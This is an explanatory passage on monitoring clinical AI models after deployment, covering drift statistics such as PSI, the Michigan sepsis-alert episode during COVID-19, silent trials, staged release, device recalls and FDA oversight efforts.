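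### Drift monitoring, step by step

Because right answers are slow to arrive, many teams monitor the data instead, which requires no labels:

1. Choose a reference sample from a time when the model worked well, such as its first month in use.
2. Collect a live sample, such as last week's cases.
3. Sort both samples into the same groups and calculate a distance between them.
4. If the distance exceeds a threshold, have someone investigate.

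A common distance is the population stability index (PSI):

PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) × ln(qᵢ / pᵢ).

Here pᵢ is the share of the reference sample in group i, and qᵢ is the share of the live sample in that group. The index is zero if the shares are identical, and any difference makes it larger. A rule of thumb from credit scoring is that values below 0.1 indicate stability, values above 0.25 indicate a large shift, and values in between are worth checking.

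The groups can be defined by ranges of an input, such as patient age, or by the model's outputs. The simplest version has two groups, patients with an alert and patients without. One hospital's experience in 2020 shows how this works.

### The sepsis alerts of April 2020

The University of Michigan's hospital was using Epic's original sepsis model when the pandemic began. Finlayson and colleagues report in a letter that the hospital deactivated the model in April 2020 because of spurious alerts. Fever had been a useful sign of bacterial sepsis, but now many patients had fevers from COVID-19. Nurses complained about the number of alerts, and the hospital paused them between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. The hospital already had a committee with authority over clinical AI, which one of the letter's authors chaired.

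Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later checked whether the nurses were right about the volume. Across the hospitals, alerts rose from 953 to 1,363 a day between the week three weeks before the first COVID-19 case and the week three weeks after it, although the number of patients fell by 35%. The PSI can be calculated from their counts, with the earlier week, when 9.4% of patients had an alert, as the reference:

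| Week, counting from the first COVID-19 case | Patients with an alert | PSI |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 10.6% | 0.002 |
| Third | 15.2% | 0.03 |
| Fourth | 20.5% | 0.10 |
| Fifth | 22.8% | 0.14 |

For the fourth week, the calculation is

(0.205 − 0.094) × ln(0.205/0.094) + (0.795 − 0.906) × ln(0.795/0.906) ≈ 0.10.

With the usual threshold of 0.1, a monitoring program would have raised an alarm in the fourth week, no sooner than the nurses did. A threshold of 0.01 would have raised it a week earlier, with no false alarms in the two months before the pandemic, when the index never reached 0.001. But a good threshold is easy to pick afterwards, and the counts from a single hospital would vary more than these totals.

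The extra alerts were not necessarily wrong. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, but this can explain only part of the increase. Even if none of the patients who stayed away would have set off an alert, their absence would have raised the share with alerts only to 14% (953 of 6,634). The other 410 daily alerts must have come from a change in the patients who were there. Some of those patients may have needed urgent attention, and Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy. They point out that even accurate alerts can be a burden when staff are short, and that hospitals had designed their response to the alerts around bacterial sepsis.

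The nurses noticed this failure because it gave them extra work. If the pandemic had instead made the model miss more patients, they would have had fewer alerts and less reason to complain.

### What a drift statistic gets wrong

Many shifts are harmless. In the kidney project, the share of images from Philips ultrasound machines fell from 60% in the training data to 23% among the first new patients, while the shares from Toshiba and Samsung machines rose. The population stability index (PSI) calculated from Kwong and colleagues' counts is about 0.73, nearly three times the level usually considered large. The new patients were also younger, and the balance between left and right kidneys had shifted.

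The model did fail on these patients, but mostly because its training images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Its AUC on the new images was 0.50, no better than chance. Adding age and kidney side to the model raised the AUC only to 0.51, while saving the new images as JPEGs raised it to 0.84. The different machines may explain part of the remaining gap from the original 0.90. A monitoring program that tracked age, kidney side and machine would have raised three alarms but missed the change in file format.

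Missing a real failure is more dangerous than raising a false alarm. Suppose 20% of a hospital's patients have a fever both before and after a new virus arrives, but the share of feverish patients with bacterial sepsis falls from 30% to 6%. The PSI for fever is zero, yet a model that relies on fever to predict sepsis has become much less useful. This is concept shift, and no statistic computed only from inputs can detect it.

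Monitoring the model's outputs doesn't help in this example either, since the same inputs produce the same scores. Monitoring does help with the dirty camera in the eye clinic, where the share of patients flagged fell from 18% to 9%. But the PSI for that change is only 0.07, which counts as stable under the usual rule, even though the model now misses more than half of the people with disease. With 1,000 patients in each sample, chance alone would produce a PSI of about 0.002, so a threshold based on the clinic's normal variation would work better than the usual rule.

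Slow drift is also easy to miss. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010 on patients from 2017–2019. For every 100 patients, of whom about 11 had sepsis, the model missed one more case and gave seven more false alarms than in the earlier period. Staff would hardly notice one extra missed case per 100 patients, especially if the change took nearly a decade.

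### What it costs to check the answers

The surest way to detect a fall in accuracy is to label a random sample of live cases and count the errors. The number of cases needed to detect a fall from p₀ to p₁ is roughly

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]².

The constant 1.645 belongs to a one-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. The constant 0.842 gives 80% power, meaning that the test detects a real fall of this size four times out of five. For a fall from 90% to 85%, the formula gives (0.794/0.05)², or about 250 cases. If an expert can label ten a week, the check takes 25 weeks:

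| Fall in accuracy | Labelled cases | Time at ten a week |
|---|---|---|
| 90% to 80% | 70 | 7 weeks |
| 90% to 85% | 250 | 25 weeks |
| 90% to 88% | 1,470 | Nearly 3 years |

The delay before each answer is known adds to this. If doctors need two years to find out whether a child's kidney requires surgery, a fall from 90% to 85% that starts today will take about two and a half years to confirm.

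Checking sensitivity takes more labelled images than checking accuracy because only ill patients count towards it. The regrading programme in Tamil Nadu labelled about 400 images a quarter, and 3.7% of the patients had severe or worse retinopathy. At that rate, collecting 250 such cases would take more than four years.

Choosing the cases carefully can save most of this work. The fall from 90% to 88% in the table could come from a small group of cases on which the model's accuracy has dropped to 50%. A random sample would need 1,470 cases to detect the fall, but ten cases from the affected group would be enough. A model that is still 90% accurate on that group would get six or fewer of the ten right only about 1% of the time, compared with 83% of the time if its accuracy had fallen to 50%.

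It is hard to know which group to examine. Finlayson and colleagues suggest tracking accuracy separately by demographic characteristics and existing illnesses. Wong, Currey and colleagues did this for Epic's newer sepsis model and found no age, sex, racial or ethnic group for which it performed markedly better or worse than the group's sepsis rate would suggest. But small groups can give false reassurance. The final kidney model detected all six obstructed kidneys among the girls in its last test, but a sample that small is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 61%. A drift statistic can suggest where to look. If images from a new scanner suddenly make up 15% of the total, an expert can label a few dozen of those first.

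### Silent trials

In a silent trial, also called shadow mode, a model runs on live cases while doctors work as usual without seeing its outputs. Kwong and colleagues discovered the problem with the image files this way. Their model had reached an AUC of 0.90 on held-out images, with 92% sensitivity and 69% specificity. Between August and December 2020, a separate research team ran it on 523 kidneys from new patients, and it classed every one as needing surgery.

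The model's sensitivity rose to 100% but its specificity was zero, so monitoring sensitivity alone would have hidden the failure. If doctors had been using the model, it might have led to unnecessary invasive tests, which for this condition can involve a catheter and a radioactive tracer. The team corrected the file format, retrained the model on both sets of images and ran a second silent trial. The AUC was then 0.91 to 0.92, though about half of the kidneys that did not need surgery still triggered an alert.

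Silent trials are still uncommon. *STEP* (2026) cites a review that found 75 silent evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries, whereas the United States alone has authorised more than 1,600 AI-enabled devices. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* notes that silent trials have no formal guidance and that their terms and reporting vary widely.

A silent trial can't show how people will react to a model, because they don't see its output. *High Time for Pathology AI* points out that such a trial can't directly show whether a model reduces pathologists' workload or reporting time. In the Thai eye clinics, a silent trial would have revealed the rejected photographs, but not that nurses would discourage patients from taking part.

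### Staged release and hazard analysis

Staged release can find such problems because the model's outputs affect a limited number of people. In Thailand, Beede's team found the referral problems this way and changed the procedure during the study. British regulators are considering a similar approach on a larger scale, with draft guidance that would restrict five AI tools for prostate cancer imaging to a two-year trial period instead of full adoption, according to a summary on the site that published Yesil (2026), *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*.

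A short first stage can miss slow failures as well as rare ones. Recall dates suggest that problems often take a long time to surface. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Among those that manufacturers later recalled, the median time from authorisation to recall was 458 days, and three quarters were recalled after more than 263 days. Someone may have noticed the fault well before the recall, but a three-month trial would probably have ended too soon to reveal the faults in many of these devices.

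Before launch, people can use hazard analysis to list what could go wrong, how much harm it could do and what would prevent it. This method suits dangers too rare to appear in a trial, such as Cruise's faulty collision response. Its benefit is hard to measure because there are no incidents to count once engineers have designed out a hazard.

Hazard analysis and silent trials work well together. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a British project in which a system for reading chest X-rays first ran silently, in shadow mode. The team used the results to choose the system's settings and to prepare a safety case, which sets out the evidence that a system is safe enough to use. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* recommends stress-testing a model before its outputs reach doctors,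 for example on images that show unusual anatomy or are distorted by metal implants.

Identifying a hazard doesn't remove it. Uber trained its operators to watch for people crossing outside crosswalks but did not design its software to account for them. Analysts can also overlook hazards that seem trivial, such as the difference between JPEG and PNG files, which few people would have listed as a danger to infants.

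### Incident reports and recalls

Once a medical device is on sale, manufacturers in the United States must report certain malfunctions and injuries to the FDA, and doctors and nurses may do so voluntarily. The reports go into a public database called MAUDE. Ren and colleagues searched it, along with safety notices from 18 European countries, for the same 903 devices:

| | Devices | Later or earlier recall |
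|---|---|---|
| Entry in at least one database | 77 | 21 (27%) |
| No entry in either | 826 | 22 (2.7%) |

A device with an entry was therefore about ten times as likely to have been recalled. But an entry isn't necessarily an early warning, since the European notices announce corrective action and may result from the same problem as the recall. 22 of the 43 recalled devices had no entry in either database, so anyone who relied on these reports would have missed about half of them.

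Reports depend on somebody noticing that something is wrong. A nurse can report a scanner that overheats, but when software misses a tumour, the result may look like a clean scan until the patient falls ill, and by then people may not connect the illness with the software.

Recalls show that some problems are discovered. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found 182 recall events involving 60 of 950 devices. It counted each pairing of a recall number with a device as one event, so a single device could have many. Of the 182 events, 109 were due to diagnostic or measurement errors, and 79 (43%) happened within a year of the device's clearance. When the study ended, 108 recalls were still unresolved.

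Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for company type, clearance year and medical specialty. This fits the idea that manufacturers had not tested them enough. Ren and colleagues found weaker evidence. In their data, manufacturers recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one, but the difference was much less certain after adjustment for other characteristics.

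These figures don't measure how often the AI itself fails. Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware but 2.1% of stand-alone software, so many of the recalls may concern ordinary mechanical or electrical faults. Ren and colleagues found that the most often reported problem among recalled devices was how people used them. Lee and colleagues' count also leaves out software updates that manufacturers did not label as recalls. A device may have no recall because it works well or because nobody has checked it.

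### Monitoring by the FDA

The FDA has recognised that authorisation alone isn't enough. In January 2025 it published draft guidance saying manufacturers should generally have "a postmarket performance monitoring plan", HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices* reports. The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when the agency made finishing it a priority for the next 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

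The agency has also asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices* describes the agency's concern that developers test many devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which poorly predict how the devices will behave in changing conditions. According to the trade magazine 24x7, the agency asked which measures and data sources hospitals use and what triggers action when performance drops. The request was for discussion and did not change any rules.

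In December 2026, the patient-safety non-profit ECRI (2026) announced an FDA contract to monitor AI-enabled devices in use. Yesil reports that the project will analyse 12 months of data from participating hospitals and publish the results on public dashboards. Hospitals can join until March 2027, so the results won't be available soon. The hospitals that volunteer may be the ones that already monitor their models closely, in which case the average hospital would do worse than the dashboards show.

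ECRI had already extended its problem-reporting network to AI errors in August, and its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, said in a November talk that reports had begun to arrive. In the talk, described in Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), he also urged hospitals to decide, before introducing a tool, who has the authority to take it offline. He doubted that a clinician's quick glance at an AI-read X-ray offers much protection unless the hospital checks how often such glances catch a serious error.

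There is little evidence about how well hospitals do any of this. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found many papers that recommend clear ownership, feedback channels and rules for retiring a model, but few that describe how organisations monitor, adapt or retire models in routine practice. Michigan's hospital could act within weeks because its nurses had a way to report complaints and a committee could turn the alerts off. A hospital with a better drift statistic but no such committee might have detected the problem sooner and still left the alerts on.
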